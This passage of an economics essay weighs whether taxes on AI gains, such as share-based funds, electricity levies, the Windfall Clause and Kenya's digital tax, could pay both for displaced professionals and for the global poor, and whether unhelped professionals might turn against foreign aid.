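Although the two American programmes look respectable in dollars, a dollar brings a very poor household far more welfare, so retraining does much less good than cash in Kenya or bed nets. The government gets back what it spends on wage insurance, so only the money needed to start it competes with bed nets. Replacing workers' full income for fifteen years would plainly compete with bed nets for money.

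### Could taxes on AI pay for both?

Governments could help both groups by taxing the gains from AI instead of splitting a fixed budget. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, income from capital and other non-labour sources rises by almost a third of what American GDP would have been without AI, or roughly $10 trillion a year. Taxing that increase at 10% would raise about $1 trillion a year. Two years of support for 15 million displaced professionals, at $67,000 each, would cost about $500 billion a year. That would leave $500 billion a year for the poor in low-income regions, more than twice what all rich countries now give in foreign aid. In the modest scenario there is far less to tax, but few professionals lose their jobs, so supporting them also costs much less.

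A government that taxed only AI companies might eventually raise plenty of money, but too little when the first accountants needed help. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which some workers compete with AI, others build it, and the rest do neither. If a single company controls AI, its profits are at first too small to compensate the workers whose pay falls, so the government also has to tax the people who build AI, whose wages are rising. Later the company's profits grow large enough to cover all the compensation.

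The model also implies that breaking up an AI monopoly to help workers would displace more of them, because a monopolist charges more for AI and firms adopt it more slowly. But a monopoly makes the economy smaller, leaving less to share. Jackson and Kanik model only one economy, so the farmer doesn't appear in it.

Legislators have begun to propose taxes of this kind. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe several American proposals:

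- Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced his plan for a public fund of AI shares as a bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would collect the shares through a one-time tax.
- Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental protection.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of the energy data centres use.
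- OpenAI has revived Sam Altman's idea of an American Equity Fund, which would share the gains from owning AI.

The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), an article by a member of Congress, proposes spending the revenue from an AI tax on a mass employment programme. Virginia has already approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. None of these measures is designed to share money with poor countries, although Anthropic says the principles behind its own framework should apply globally.

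An electricity tax is easy to collect because utilities already meter what data centres use. But companies may respond by building elsewhere, and officials would struggle to separate AI from other computing. A share-based tax avoids some of these problems and lets the public gain if AI companies become more valuable. The best-known model for a public wealth fund is Alaska's, which invests some of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend.

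*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous relative to the world economy. This would not need a new law, and making the promise early is cheap because no company expects to earn that much. The money could go to people anywhere.

Suppose the company pays 1 percent of any profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent of anything above that. With world output at $110 trillion, a company with an annual profit of $1 trillion would pay about $9 billion, while one with a profit of $2 trillion would pay about $190 billion. The clause would therefore raise very little unless one company became far more profitable than any in history. No leading AI company appears to have signed such a clause. The closest thing may be the OpenAI Foundation, a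 charity that received about a quarter of OpenAI's shares in 2025. It promised $25 billion for health research and protection against risks from AI, both of which also benefit people outside the United States.

Poor countries can also tax foreign AI companies themselves. Kenya introduced a tax in December 2024 that takes about 3 percent of what foreign digital businesses earn there. If a million Kenyans each paid $20 a month for an AI service, the tax would raise about $7 million a year. That is small compared with the profits rich countries can tax, and a higher rate might raise prices and slow adoption. Governments are negotiating a United Nations tax convention that could give countries more power to tax services from abroad, but the United States left the talks in 2025.

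Sharing money across borders also requires a way to deliver it. Anthropic points out that only 52 percent of the world's people have any social protection, and urges governments to build identity and payment systems before a crisis. During the pandemic, Togo sent emergency cash by mobile money, using AI to identify poor people from phone records and satellite images. Similar systems could deliver a share of AI revenue to a village like the farmer's, as long as they could also reach people without phones.

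### Will displaced professionals turn against the poor?

Another argument for helping the accountant first is political. Professionals who lose their careers and get no help may vote for politicians who promise to cut foreign aid and restrict trade, which would hurt the farmer. Professionals vote, donate and write to newspapers more than most people, so politicians might respond to them quickly.

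Job losses from trade have had political effects. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) found in *Importing Political Polarization?* that American districts facing more competition from Chinese imports became more polarised, with a net shift to the right. Most of the lost jobs were in factories, and professionals may react differently. But according to Sperling, 70 percent of Americans already fear that AI will reduce job opportunities, though unemployment is only 4.1 percent.

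Some evidence suggests that compensating workers reduces the political backlash against job losses. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), Yotam Margalit found that American voters punished the president's party where more jobs had been lost to foreign competition, but did so less where more of the affected workers had received adjustment assistance. This is encouraging, though punishing a president's party is different from turning against foreign aid. *Public Opinion and Foreign Aid Cuts in Economic Crises* (Heinrich, Kobayashi and Bryant, 2016) addresses aid more directly and found that Europeans were more willing to cut it when their own economies were in trouble.

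However, the United States made its largest aid cuts in 2025, when unemployment was about 4 percent and hardly any professionals had lost their jobs to AI. Politicians can cut aid even when few professionals are losing work, so protecting professionals' jobs may not prevent further cuts.

The value of that protection to the poor depends on how much it lowers the chance of aid cuts. If it made it five percentage points less likely that a $40 billion aid budget would be halved, it would be worth $1 billion a year to the people who rely on the aid. A rich country could reasonably spend that much on its professionals for the sake of the poor, as long as the money didn't come out of the aid budget. The argument is strongest for wage insurance and temporary support, which cost little or pay for themselves, and much weaker for replacing high salaries until retirement, which could easily cost more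 than the aid it was meant to protect.
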